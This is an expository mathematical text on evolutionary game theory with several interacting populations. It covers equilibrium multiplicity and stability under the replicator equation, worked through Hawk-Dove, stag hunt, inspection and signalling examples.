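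A small difference in payoffs can replace the whole line of equilibria with a single point. Masuda shows this for the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it adds β to each driver's payoff. Shovelling subtracts 1 from a driver's payoff, or ½ if both shovel. A driver does better by shovelling only if the share of shovellers is below (β − 1)/(β − ½). If β is 1.5 in two equally large populations, this threshold is 0.5 for both, and every state in which half of all drivers shovel is an equilibrium. If β is 1.52 in one population and 1.48 in the other, the thresholds are about 0.51 and 0.49. At the only equilibrium, everyone in the first population then shovels and nobody in the second does, so the total share is still one half.

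### Sources of multiplicity

Several Nash equilibria can be stable at once, as in more than a third of the two-population games that Song and colleagues generated with random payoffs. Multiple equilibria can arise when members of a population gain from doing what most others do. In the stag hunt (Miękisz 2018, *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*), two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and get 5 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. It is therefore best to hunt stags if everybody else does, and likewise for hares. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which 3/5 hunt stags, but it is unstable. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) notes that mixed equilibria of such games are unstable under a broad set of learning dynamics, but also constructs exceptions.

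*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) calls populations of this kind coordinating. They prefer A when y is above their threshold, whereas anticoordinating populations prefer A when y is below theirs. To find the equilibria, we can calculate for each y the fraction F(y) of agents for whom A is the better action. At a pure equilibrium, F(y) = y. *Fuzzy Conventions* (2021) uses a similar curve and finds equilibria where it crosses the diagonal.

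In the example of Morimoto and colleagues, F equals 0.5 when y is below population 2's threshold of 0.75, and 0.8 when y is above it. F therefore meets the diagonal at 0.5 and 0.8 and jumps across it at 0.75, which gives the three equilibria. This requires population 2 to be large enough to move y across its own threshold. If population 2 made up 20 percent of all agents and population 1 made up 30 percent, y could reach only 0.7 with population 1 playing B, and (0, 0, 1) would be the only equilibrium.

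Each additional coordinating population can add another jump. For example, ten equally large populations could have thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the three with the lowest thresholds use A, y is 0.3, which is above their thresholds and below all the others, so nobody wants to switch. The same holds if the k populations with the lowest thresholds use A, for any k from zero to ten, so there are eleven strict equilibria. Each pair of neighbouring strict equilibria has an unstable one between them, in which a single population is mixed, so there are 21 equilibria in total.

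If all populations are anticoordinating and have different thresholds, F can only fall as y rises, so it crosses the diagonal once and there is one equilibrium. Under aggregate matching with two actions and different thresholds, there can therefore be several equilibria only if at least one population is coordinating. Milchtaich proves a similar result for any number of actions. If crowding lowers payoffs, all equilibria have the same total shares and payoffs, and generically there is only one.

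When populations prefer different conventions, there can be additional equilibria in which they don't share one. Masuda analysed a game in which agents in two equally large populations earn something only if they use the same action as their opponent. Members of population 1 get 1.3 when both use A and 0.7 when both use B, while members of population 2 get 0.8 and 1.2. Their thresholds are 0.35 and 0.6. The game has stable equilibria in which everyone uses A or everyone uses B, as it would without the conflict. It also has a third, in which each population uses its preferred action and y is 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds.

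| State | Payoff in population 1 | Payoff in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Everyone uses B | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Each uses its favourite | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Each population earns less in the third equilibrium than under either convention, even the one it likes less. This equilibrium is stable because half of each agent's opponents come from its own population. Under role-separated matching, agents in this state would never meet anyone using the same action, so each would gain by switching, and the equilibrium would not exist.

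*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) simulates a similar conflict among learning agents that plant berries and differ in which color they prefer to eat. It counts a convention as established when agents plant a color other than the one you would predict from their tastes alone.

Interchangeable roles are a third source of multiple equilibria, even when no one gains from matching. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a territory. If the territory is worth 2 and a fight costs 4, a Hawk gets −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. The best reply is always the opposite of what the opponent does. When two populations meet only each other, there are two strict equilibria, one in which population 1 is all Hawks and population 2 is all Doves, and another with the roles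 reversed. There is no reason based on the payoffs to expect one rather than the other.

Small groups can have very many such equilibria. Milchtaich considers a game with as many players as actions, in which crowding lowers payoffs so much that nobody wants to share an action. Every way of giving each player a different action is then an equilibrium, so five players have 120 equilibria. In the corresponding game with large populations, these equilibria generically merge into one as each agent's influence on the total shares vanishes. But two large populations that play Hawk-Dove only against each other keep both of their equilibria, because an agent never meets members of its own population.

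By contrast, Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev (2018), in *On some models of many agent systems with competition and cooperation*, analyse an inspection game that can have a single equilibrium even though no action is dominant. Suppose an agent earns 2 by obeying the law and 4 by breaking it, but an agent who is caught earns nothing and pays a fine of 6. Inspections cost 1 and detect half of all violations, and each undetected violation costs the inspector 10. If inspectors never check, everyone breaks the law, which makes checking worthwhile. If they always check, everyone obeys, so checking is no longer worth its cost. No pure state is therefore an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is a mixed one in which 20 percent of agents break the law and 40 percent of inspectors check.

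## Which equilibria are stable when populations meet only each other

Under role-separated matching, where populations meet only each other, a state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Weibull proves this for any number of populations and actions. Strict equilibria are always pure, so a mixed state can't be asymptotically stable. The inspection game therefore has no asymptotically stable state, because both populations are mixed in its only equilibrium. Two populations that play Hawk-Dove only against each other have two strict equilibria and a mixed one, and only the strict ones are asymptotically stable.

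### Rare deviations from a pure state

Suppose that everyone in population k uses action i, and a few members then switch to action j. Almost all members still use i, so the population's average payoff is almost exactly the payoff of i. The share of deviators then changes at approximately the rate

dx_j^k/dt ≈ x_j^k (u_j^k − u_i^k)

The share of a rare strategy grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its payoff minus that of the common strategy. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a hunter who goes after a hare while everyone else hunts stags earns 3 instead of 5. The rate is −2, so the share of hare hunters falls by about 86 percent per time unit.

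At a strict equilibrium, all these payoff differences are negative. Payoffs change continuously with the state, so the differences stay negative even if a few agents deviate in several populations at once. The deviating actions then die out, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the payoff differences are the eigenvalues of the equation at a pure state. An eigenvalue is the exponential rate at which a small disturbance in a particular direction grows, or dies out if the rate is negative. The calculation also works when agents meet members of their own population, so strict equilibria are stable under all three matching rules.

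A pure equilibrium that isn't strict has at least one deviation that earns exactly as much as the common action. Nothing then pushes the deviators back. In an example from Dubey and colleagues, with numbers filled in, each of two populations has two actions. The first earns 1 more than the second against an opponent who uses the second, and the same against an opponent who uses the first. If x and y are the shares of the first action in the two populations, then

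dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

Everyone using the first action is an equilibrium. From any mixed state, the share using the first action rises in both populations, but the two shares grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays constant. Populations that start at (0.9, 0.8) end up at about (1, 0.89). Population 2 stops there because nobody in population 1 still uses the second action, which leaves the members of population 2 indifferent between the two actions. Only populations that start with equal shares reach (1, 1).

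### Why mixed equilibria do not attract

The other half of the theorem depends on the matching rule. Hofbauer gives a short proof that uses logarithms. For two populations with two actions, let x and y be the shares of action A, and define

r = ln(x/(1 − x)) and s = ln(y/(1 − y))

The number r is zero when population 1 is evenly split, large when almost everyone in it uses A, and very negative when almost nobody does. In these coordinates, the replicator equation becomes

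dr/dt = f(s)

ds/dt = g(r)

Here f(s) is the advantage of A over B in population 1. It depends only on population 2, because members of population 1 never meet each other. Likewise, g(r) depends only on population 1.

In the plane with coordinates r and s, all states in the same horizontal row have the same s, so they move sideways at the same speed. This motion slides the rows of a small rectangle of starting states past each other, like cards in a deck, without changing the area they cover. The vertical motion does the same to the columns. By Liouville's theorem, the area also stays constant when both motions happen together.

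If a mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, all states in some region around it would converge to it. The region would eventually fit inside an arbitrarily small disc, so its area would shrink to zero, which is impossible if the area stays constant.

With more actions, we take the logarithm of each action's share divided by that of a reference action in the same population. Each logarithm changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference between the two actions, which again depends only on the other populations, so the dynamics preserve volume instead of area. If a state leaves some actions unused, the same argument applies to the smaller game with only the actions in use.

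Pure states can attract nearby states despite this, because they are infinitely far away in the logarithmic coordinates. Any region around a pure state has infinite volume, so states can keep flowing towards it without being compressed. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid, and credits the mathematician Ethan Akin with discovering the property.

The argument also rules out attracting cycles along which every action's share of its population stays above some fixed positive level. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) shows that only pure states can still attract all nearby starting states when payoffs determine the acceleration of change, or a higher derivative, instead of its speed.

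If agents also met members of their own population, f would depend on r as well as s. States in the same row could then move at different speeds, and the area could shrink. But *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) proves that the dynamics still preserve volume if every game within a population is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Selten's theorem

Reinhard Selten reached a similar conclusion without an equation for change over time. *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten 1978, published in a journal in 1980) considers contests in which the two animals have different roles, such as a territory owner and an intruder. Chance assigns the roles, and a strategy specifies what to do in each. According to Tu and Juang's summary in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), Selten found that a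 strategy is evolutionarily stable if and only if its behaviour in the two roles forms a strict equilibrium.

Mixed strategies fail because they can't resist some mutants. If owners mix two actions, both must be equally good against the intruders. A mutant could always use one of them as an owner and behave like everyone else as an intruder. In a population without roles, a mixed strategy can resist such a mutant by earning more against it than the mutant earns against itself. But an owner never meets another owner, so two mutants never both use the unusual behaviour in the same encounter. The mutant therefore earns exactly as much as everyone else, however common it becomes, and selection doesn't remove it.

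Evolutionary stability has several extensions to separate populations. Taylor's 1979 definition requires mutants to have a lower total payoff than residents, summed over all populations. Ross Cressman later required only that mutants do worse in at least one population. Weibull proves that only strict equilibria satisfy either definition.

Dubey and colleagues find that the answer changes if the definition covers only mutants that appear in both populations at once. In Matching Pennies, when both populations deviate slightly from the even mixture, the mutants always do better in one population and worse in the other. The mixed equilibrium therefore passes a test that requires mutants to do worse in at least one population, but it is still only neutrally stable under the replicator equation.

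### Hawk-Dove in one population and in two

Suppose the territory in the Hawk-Dove game is worth 4 and a fight causes a total loss of 6. A Hawk then gets −1 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove. If a share q of opponents are Hawks, the advantage of playing Hawk is 2 − 3q, which is positive when q is below two thirds and negative when it is above.

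In a single population with a share x of Hawks, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)

The share of Hawks rises if it is below 2/3 and falls if it is above, so it settles at 2/3 as long as both actions are present at the start. The eigenvalue there is −2/3.

If two populations meet only each other, their shares of Hawks change according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x)

The state (2/3, 2/3) is still an equilibrium, but its eigenvalues are −2/3 and +2/3. The negative eigenvalue applies when both populations deviate equally in the same direction. If both have slightly too many Hawks, Doves do better in both and the excess disappears. But if the populations deviate in opposite directions, with slightly more Hawks in population 1 and slightly fewer in population 2, Hawks do better in population 1 and Doves do better in population 2. The difference then grows at the rate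 given by the positive eigenvalue, doubling about once per time unit while it is small.

Hofbauer shows that the eigenvalues at a fully mixed equilibrium always come in pairs of opposite sign, so an equilibrium that attracts in some directions must repel in others. Such a rest point is called a saddle. In this game, the repulsion leads the populations to one of the two strict equilibria, in which one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves.

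The two populations follow the same equations, so if they start with equal shares of Hawks, their shares stay equal. Paths that start elsewhere can't cross this line of equal shares, so the population that starts with a larger share of Hawks becomes all Hawks and the other becomes all Doves. This happens however small the initial difference is, provided that both actions are present in both populations. At the mixed equilibrium, every agent earns 2/3 on average. Once the populations specialise, Hawks earn 4 and Doves earn nothing. The average over both populations rises from 2/3 to 2 because agents no longer fight.

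The mixed equilibrium is unstable only if the populations are separate. It can become stable again if agents meet members of their own population often enough, as the next section explains.

### Opposed interests and closed orbits

With two populations and two actions each, three patterns are possible, leaving aside games in which payoffs happen to be exactly equal.

| Payoffs | Examples | Strict equilibria | Mixed equilibrium |
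|---|---|---|---|
| At least one population has a dominant action | Prisoner's Dilemma | one | none |
| Both populations do best by matching, or both by differing | stag hunt, Hawk-Dove | two | saddle |
| One does best by matching and the other by differing | Matching Pennies, inspection game | none | centre |

A centre is a rest point surrounded by closed orbits. In games with this last pattern, we can label the actions so that

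dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − (a + b)y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)((c + d)x − c)

where a, b, c and d are positive numbers. The mixed equilibrium is at x = c/(c + d) and y = a/(a + b). Hofbauer gives a quantity that never changes along a path:

H = c ln x + d ln(1 − x) + a ln y + b ln(1 − y)

We can verify this by differentiating H with respect to time and substituting the two equations. The contributions of the two populations then cancel.

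H is highest at the mixed equilibrium and falls in every direction from it. Since H stays constant as the populations adapt, they move around the equilibrium along a curve where H has the same value. The equilibrium is therefore neutrally stable, meaning that populations that start near it stay near it but never reach it.

In the inspection game of Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev, let x be the share of agents who break the law and y the share of inspectors who check. With the payoffs from the previous section, breaking the law has an advantage of 2 − 5y and checking has an advantage of 5x − 1. This gives a = 2, b = 3, c = 1 and d = 4, so

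H = ln x + 4 ln(1 − x) + 2 ln y + 3 ln(1 − y)

At the equilibrium, 20 percent of agents break the law and 40 percent of inspectors check. Suppose instead that only 10 percent of inspectors check, while the share of violators is still 20 percent. Violations then become more common, which makes checking worthwhile. As checking spreads, violations fall, and checking eventually declines again. We can work out how far these swings go by comparing values of H, without solving the equations. The share of violators moves between about 2 and 59 percent, and the share of inspectors who check between 10 and about 77 percent. The populations repeat this cycle forever. Smaller cycles near the equilibrium last about 6.4 time units.

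### Small changes that destroy the closed orbits

The closed orbits depend on an exact balance. Maynard Smith's adjusted equation upsets this balance by dividing each population's rate of change by that population's average payoff. Weibull applies the equation to Matching Pennies, after adding a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, and the populations spiral in to the mixed equilibrium.

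In Matching Pennies, the losing population always moves towards an even split, while the winning one moves away from it. These movements balance over a full cycle under the standard equation. Under the adjusted equation, the losing population adapts faster because its average payoff is lower, so the movement towards the equilibrium is stronger.

The attraction can be very weak. Suppose the payoff is 0.1 for losing and 2.1 for winning, and that one population starts evenly split while 60 percent of the other shows heads. The swings take about 26 cycles to halve. With payoffs of 3 for losing and 5 for winning, they take about 95, because the two populations' average payoffs differ less in relative terms. The approach also slows near the equilibrium, so halving the swings again takes about four times as long.

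According to Hofbauer, the adjusted equation makes the mixed equilibrium attracting in all constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Other ways of varying the speed of adaptation have the opposite effect. For example, if a population adapted faster when it was doing well, the populations in Matching Pennies would spiral outwards until, most of the time, nearly everyone within each population played the same strategy.

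Occasional random changes of action can also stabilise a centre. Bauer and colleagues add a mutation term to the replicator equation, so that agents switch to a randomly chosen action at a low rate, regardless of its payoff. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, mutation towards an even split at a rate of 0.01 per time unit halves the size of small oscillations about every 69 time units, or 11 cycles.

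The saddle in Hawk-Dove is more robust. The adjusted equation multiplies the saddle's eigenvalues by a positive number, so one remains positive. Mutation at a rate of 0.01 lowers the positive eigenvalue from about 0.67 to 0.66, so the equilibrium is still unstable. Bauer and colleagues prove that sufficiently rare mutation can't stabilise any fully mixed equilibrium of this kind.

With three or more actions, even neutral stability is exceptional. Hofbauer analyses equilibria with three actions per population where the eigenvalues imply only rotation, with neither growth nor decay, and finds that they are generically unstable because of effects that the eigenvalues don't capture. States move away so slowly that only a long simulation shows the instability. Constant-sum games are an exception, because they still have a conserved quantity that keeps states near the equilibrium. Hofbauer left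 open whether isolated mixed equilibria can be stable in any games other than constant-sum games and their rescaled versions.

### Games without a strict equilibrium

If a game has no strict equilibrium, no single state is asymptotically stable, but it may still be possible to predict which actions will survive. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games*, therefore consider sets of states. The states that use only a chosen subset of each population's actions form a face. A face is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and approach it, even if they never settle at a single state.

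Ritzberger and Weibull prove that a face is asymptotically stable if and only if it is closed under weakly better replies. This means that at every state in the face, every action not used in the face earns less than its population's average. Because payoffs are continuous, these outside actions also earn less than average at states close to the face, so they die out there. If an outside action instead earns at least the average at some state in the face, then at some pure state in the face, some agents could switch to an outside action without earning less. The dynamics don't push these agents back, so the face isn't asymptotically stable.

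A face consisting of a single pure state is closed if and only if that state is a strict equilibrium, so the theorem extends the earlier result. The theorem also holds for every dynamic in which actions that earn more than their population's average spread and those that earn less decline. The adjusted equation is one of these dynamics, so although it can turn a centre into an attracting point, it can't change which faces are stable.

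Weibull applies the theorem to a signalling game between the owners of a territory and intruders. In each encounter, the owner is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The owner signals that it is strong or weak, and a false signal lowers its payoff by 10. The intruder sees only the signal, and then fights or retreats. A fight lowers the owner's payoff by 20. The intruder gains 10 by fighting a weak owner and loses 10 by fighting a strong one.

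Each population has four possible actions. The table shows the average payoffs for two of them in each population, with the owner's payoff first.

| | Intruder fights only if the signal is weak | Intruder always retreats |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner always signals strength** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Owner signals truthfully** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If intruders use only these two actions, the owners' other two actions earn −9 or less, and if owners use only their two, the intruders' other two earn −8 or less. The face is therefore closed, and the other four actions die out if they are rare at the start. But the game has no strict equilibrium. If all owners signal strength, no intruder sees a weak signal, so the intruders' two actions earn the same. Intruders can then drift towards always retreating, and once more than half do so, owners earn more by being truthful. When owners are truthful, intruders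 earn more by fighting after a weak signal.

The game also has equilibria in which all owners signal weakness and intruders fight anyone who signals strength. The only closed face that contains these equilibria is the whole state space. Intruders never see a signal of strength in them, so they can drift towards always retreating, and owners then do better by telling the truth.

Ritzberger and Weibull also prove that every asymptotically stable face contains a set of Nash equilibria such that, after any small change in the payoffs, the new game has an equilibrium close to the set. Populations that start in the face don't have to converge to these equilibria. In Matching Pennies and the inspection game, the only closed face contains all states, so the theorem doesn't rule out any states.

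More recent work represents the pure states as a network. An arrow leads from one state to another if only one population's action differs and the switch does not lower that population's payoff. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), a face is asymptotically stable exactly when no arrow leads out of it. Comparing payoffs at pure states is therefore enough to find all asymptotically stable faces.

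The network can also identify groups of pure states that do not make up a whole face. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) uses the term "sink equilibrium" for a group in which following the arrows can lead from any state to any other, but never out of the group. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member. In the inspection game, the four pure states together form a sink equilibrium because the arrows between them run in a circle.

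*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a cycle of arrows with no way out corresponds to an attractor of the replicator equation. If the cycle has more than four steps, the populations approach a path along the edges between its pure states, so at most one population at a time is noticeably mixed. The cycle in the inspection game has only four steps, and there the conserved quantity H keeps each path at a distance from the edges.

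## Which equilibria are stable when agents also meet their own population

When populations meet only each other, no mixed state is asymptotically stable, because the payoffs in a population don't depend on its own behaviour. Suppose Hawks become slightly too common in population 1. Its members still face the same opponents from population 2, so nothing directly reduces the excess. If they also meet each other, they face more Hawks, so playing Hawk earns a lower payoff and the excess shrinks.

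With two populations and two actions, we can say exactly when this effect is strong enough. Let x_1 and x_2 be the shares of action A in the two populations, and f_1 and f_2 the advantage of A over B. Let s_ij be the change in f_i per unit of x_j. The numbers s_11 and s_22 then describe how a population's behaviour affects its own members, and s_12 and s_21 describe how it affects the other population. A state in which both populations are mixed is asymptotically stable if

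x_1(1 − x_1)s_11 + x_2(1 − x_2)s_22 < 0 and s_11 s_22 > s_12 s_21

Under these conditions, both eigenvalues have negative real parts. The real part of a complex eigenvalue gives the rate of growth, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Under role-separated matching, s_11 and s_22 are zero, so the first condition always fails. When agents also meet their own population, it holds only if, in at least one population, an action becomes less attractive as it becomes more common there.

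### Hawk-Dove with both kinds of encounter

Take again the Hawk-Dove game in which a territory is worth 4 and a fight costs 6, so that playing Hawk has an advantage of 2 − 3q when a share q of an agent's opponents are Hawks. Under coupled matching, encounters with the other population have weight κ, so the shares of Hawks change according to

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(2 − 3[(1 − κ)x_1 + κx_2])

dx_2/dt = x_2(1 − x_2)(2 − 3[(1 − κ)x_2 + κx_1])

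In *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, Martínez Martínez (2016) gives the eigenvalues of every rest point of this model, which he developed with Benndorf and Normann. At the symmetric state (2/3, 2/3), the eigenvalues are −2/3 and −(2/3)(1 − 2κ). The first applies when both populations deviate equally in the same direction, and it is negative for every κ.

The second applies when the two populations deviate in opposite directions. Suppose the share of Hawks is too high by ε in population 1 and too low by ε in population 2. The share of Hawks among population 1's opponents is then (1 − κ)ε − κε = (1 − 2κ)ε higher than at the equilibrium. If κ is below 1/2, this is positive, so Hawks in population 1 get a lower payoff than Doves and the excess shrinks. If κ is above 1/2, members of population 1 mostly meet population 2, where Hawks are too rare, and the excess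 grows. At κ = 0.4, the difference between the populations halves about every five time units, and at κ = 0.6, it doubles about as fast while it is small.

Just above κ = 1/2, the populations separate only partly. One of them, say population 1, becomes all Hawks. Members of population 2 are then indifferent if two thirds of their opponents are Hawks, which requires

x_2 = (2 − 3κ)/(3 − 3κ)

At this state, the share of rare Doves in population 1 changes at the rate −(2κ − 1)/(1 − κ), so it shrinks if κ exceeds 1/2. Deviations in population 2 change at the rate −x_2, so they shrink as long as some of its members play Hawk. The state has a positive x_2 only if κ is below 2/3, so it is asymptotically stable when κ is between 1/2 and 2/3.

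The remaining candidate is complete separation, with population 1 all Hawks and population 2 all Doves. Its eigenvalues are 1 − 3κ for rare Doves in population 1 and 2 − 3κ for rare Hawks in population 2. Both are negative only if κ is above 2/3. Below that value, members of population 2 meet each other often enough that a Hawk among them gains more from the Doves in its own population than it loses in fights with the Hawks in population 1.

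| κ | Hawks in population 1 | Hawks in population 2 | Payoff in population 1 | Payoff in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In the last three rows, the state with the populations exchanged is equally stable. All other rest points are unstable.

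The stable state changes abruptly at κ = 1/2. Just below this value, two thirds of each population play Hawk, while just above it, all of one population and about a third of the other do. At exactly 1/2, both populations face the same mixture of opponents and have the same indifference threshold, so every state in which two thirds of all agents play Hawk is a rest point. These states form a line that connects the equilibrium that is stable just below 1/2 to those that are stable just above it.

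The first change happens at κ = 1/2 whatever the payoffs. The second happens at v/c or 1 − v/c, whichever is larger, where v is the value of the territory and c is the cost of a fight. If v is exactly half of c, both changes happen at κ = 1/2, and the populations go straight from identical behaviour to complete separation. If v is less than half of c, then between the two changes one population is all Doves and the other has both Hawks and Doves. Martínez Martínez also lets encounters within a population be a different game from encounters between populations, where each game has two actions and symmetric payoffs. The stable states can then change in 21 different ways as κ rises from 0 to 1.

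So far, both populations have had the same payoffs. Suppose instead that members of population 1 value the territory at 4.2 and members of population 2 at 3.84, so that their thresholds are 0.70 and 0.64. Setting both advantages to zero and subtracting one equation from the other gives

x_1 − x_2 = 0.06/(1 − 2κ)

Without encounters between the populations, 70 percent of population 1 and 64 percent of population 2 play Hawk. At κ = 0.4, the shares are 82 and 52 percent. At about κ = 0.45, population 1 becomes all Hawks, although the two populations value the territory almost equally. As κ approaches 1/2, a small difference in payoffs produces a larger difference in behaviour.

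Encounters within a population can also end the cycles between populations with opposed interests. In an example from Dubey and colleagues, population 1 does best by differing from population 2, and population 2 does best by matching population 1. When they meet only each other, the advantages of A are 2 − 3x_2 and 7x_1 − 4, and the populations circle around (0.57, 0.67) forever. Adding one encounter within the population for each encounter between them changes the advantages to

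f_1 = 2.5 − 0.75x_1 − 3x_2

f_2 = −3.5 + 7x_1 − 0.75x_2

The equilibrium barely moves, to (0.57, 0.69), but the eigenvalues now have a real part of −0.17, so the populations spiral in toward it. Small oscillations halve in size about every four time units, which is less than one cycle.

### Aggregate matching

Under aggregate matching, all populations face the same total share y, so if their thresholds differ, at most one of them is mixed at a rest point. Call it population m, and let f_k(y) be the advantage of A in population k. The shares change according to

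dx_k/dt = x_k(1 − x_k) f_k(y), where y = Σ_k v^k x_k

In a population that uses a single action, x_k(1 − x_k) is zero, so small changes elsewhere have no immediate effect on it. The eigenvalue for its rare deviators is negative if the population strictly prefers the action it uses. In population m, f_m(y) is zero, and the eigenvalue is

v^m x_m(1 − x_m) f_m′(y)

Here f_m′(y) is the slope of f_m. It is negative if population m is anticoordinating, meaning its agents prefer whichever action is rarer relative to the population's threshold.

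A mixed rest point is therefore asymptotically stable if the mixed population prefers the rarer action and all others strictly prefer the action they use. Both conditions are also necessary. If f_m rises with y, the eigenvalue is positive, and any small excess of A makes A more attractive. If another population is also indifferent, as when thresholds coincide, the state lies on a line of rest points and so can't be asymptotically stable.

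In the example of Morimoto and colleagues, the state (0, 5/6, 1) has eigenvalues of −1.5, +1/6 and −2 for populations 1, 2 and 3. The positive eigenvalue belongs to population 2, whose members prefer the more common action. If we swap the payoffs of A and B in population 2, its advantage from A becomes 3 − 4y instead of 4y − 3. The state is still an equilibrium, but population 2's eigenvalue is now −1/6, so the state is asymptotically stable.

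The two strict equilibria disappear at the same time. Members of population 2 would do better with A when none of them use it (y = 0.5), and better with B when all of them use A (y = 0.8).

The eigenvalue of the mixed population is proportional to its size v^m. A small population hardly affects the total share, so its deviations change its payoffs very little, and it returns to equilibrium slowly. Here, a deviation in population 2 takes about four time units to halve. If that population were a tenth as large and had the same mixture at equilibrium, the deviation would take about 42 time units to halve.

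### Three tests of evolutionary stability

For two populations, the definitions of evolutionary stability differ in how they combine the payoff comparisons between residents and mutants. Let x_1* and x_2* be the equilibrium shares of A. At a nearby state, the residents' mixture in population k earns more than the population's current mixture by

R_k = (x_k* − x_k) f_k

With two actions, R_k is positive exactly when population k is moving back towards x_k*. In their review, Dubey and colleagues sort the definitions into three groups by what they require at all nearby states. The last column applies them to the symmetric state in the coupled Hawk-Dove game.

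| Residents must do better | Condition | When (2/3, 2/3) passes |
|---|---|---|
| in both populations | R_1 > 0 and R_2 > 0 | κ = 0 |
| in the sum | R_1 + R_2 > 0 | κ < 1/2 |
| in at least one population | R_1 > 0 or R_2 > 0 | κ < 1/2 |

The first test is too demanding here, even though it covers only states in which both populations deviate. Suppose population 1 has far too many Hawks and population 2 has very slightly too few. If κ is positive, members of population 2 meet too many Hawks overall, so at first even fewer of them play Hawk. The state therefore fails the test, although both populations eventually return to equilibrium if κ is below 1/2.

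Taylor's definition uses the sum, which depends on the units in which we measure payoffs. In the example with opposed interests, let d_1 and d_2 be the deviations of the two populations from equilibrium. Then

R_1 = 0.75d_1² + 3d_1d_2

R_2 = 0.75d_2² − 7d_1d_2

If both populations deviate by the same amount in the same direction, the sum is negative, so the equilibrium fails the test. If we multiply population 2's payoffs by 3/7, the terms with d_1d_2 cancel and the equilibrium passes. But payoffs in the two populations may measure different things, such as profit and travel time, so the result shouldn't depend on the choice of units.

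The third test, Cressman's, doesn't have this problem. A state that passes it is a two-species evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describe it as a generalisation of two older concepts. It reduces to strict equilibrium if the populations meet only each other. If they never meet, each population must be evolutionarily stable by itself, so both can be in mixed states.

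Every two-species ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. If the ESS uses all actions in both populations, the populations converge to it from any state in which all actions are present, as *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (2024) also notes. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with κ below 1/2, the populations therefore approach (2/3, 2/3) however different they are at the start, as long as both contain some Hawks and some Doves.

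The proof for mixed states uses a theorem about weights. A mixed state passes the third test if and only if there is a positive number r such that R_1 + rR_2 is positive at all other states. In the example above, r = 3/7 works. Dubey and colleagues use this number to define a distance from the equilibrium:

V = Σ_i x_i^1* ln(x_i^1*/x_i^1) + r Σ_i x_i^2* ln(x_i^2*/x_i^2)

Each sum is the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the current state of one population, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Under the replicator equation, V changes at the rate −(R_1 + rR_2), so it falls until the populations reach the equilibrium. By the same argument with r = 1, mixed states that pass either of the first two tests are asymptotically stable.

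A pure equilibrium that isn't strict can also become stable once agents meet their own population. The previous section included an example in which one action was better only against opponents who used the other, and only populations with equal starting shares reached the equilibrium. If agents also meet their own population, with the same payoffs, the equations become

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)[(1 − x_1) + (1 − x_2)]

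dx_2/dt = x_2(1 − x_2)[(1 − x_1) + (1 − x_2)]

Both shares now rise until the second action disappears from both populations, because users of the second action also do worse against each other. The second action disappears slowly because its disadvantage shrinks as it becomes rarer. Dubey and colleagues give a similar example in which the equilibrium fails the first test, and for some payoffs the second, but passes the third and is asymptotically stable.

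The third test can still miss a stable state. One of the random games that Song and colleagues use as an illustration has these payoff advantages, rounded to two decimals:

f_1 = 2.59 − 2.19x_1 − 6.56x_2

f_2 = −0.42 + 0.58x_1 + 0.71x_2

The state (0.42, 0.25) is asymptotically stable, but it isn't a two-species ESS. In population 2, A becomes more attractive as it becomes more common, so if only population 2 deviates, the deviation grows at first. Population 1 then reacts and pushes population 2 back. If population 2 adapted more than about four times as fast as it does, population 1 would react too slowly and the state would be unstable. A fully mixed two-species ESS stays stable at any relative speed, because changing the speeds doesn't change the direction in which either population moves. The game also has a stable pure state, (0, 1), which would be impossible if the mixed state were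 a two-species ESS.

Cressman and Apaloo apply the concept to two species that choose between two habitats. Crowding lowers an animal's payoff in each habitat, and the two species may contribute to it unequally. In a symmetric version, suppose a member of either species earns 3 − p − αq in a habitat, where p is the share of its own species there and q is the share of the other. If α is below 1, crowding by their own species hurts animals more, and an even split of both species across the habitats is a two-species ESS. If α is above 1, crowding by the other species hurts them more, and the only stable states are those in which each species has its own habitat. The Hawk-Dove game changes in the same way at κ = 1/2. With unequal habitats, there can be two stable states, one in which the species live completely apart and one in which only one species uses both habitats.

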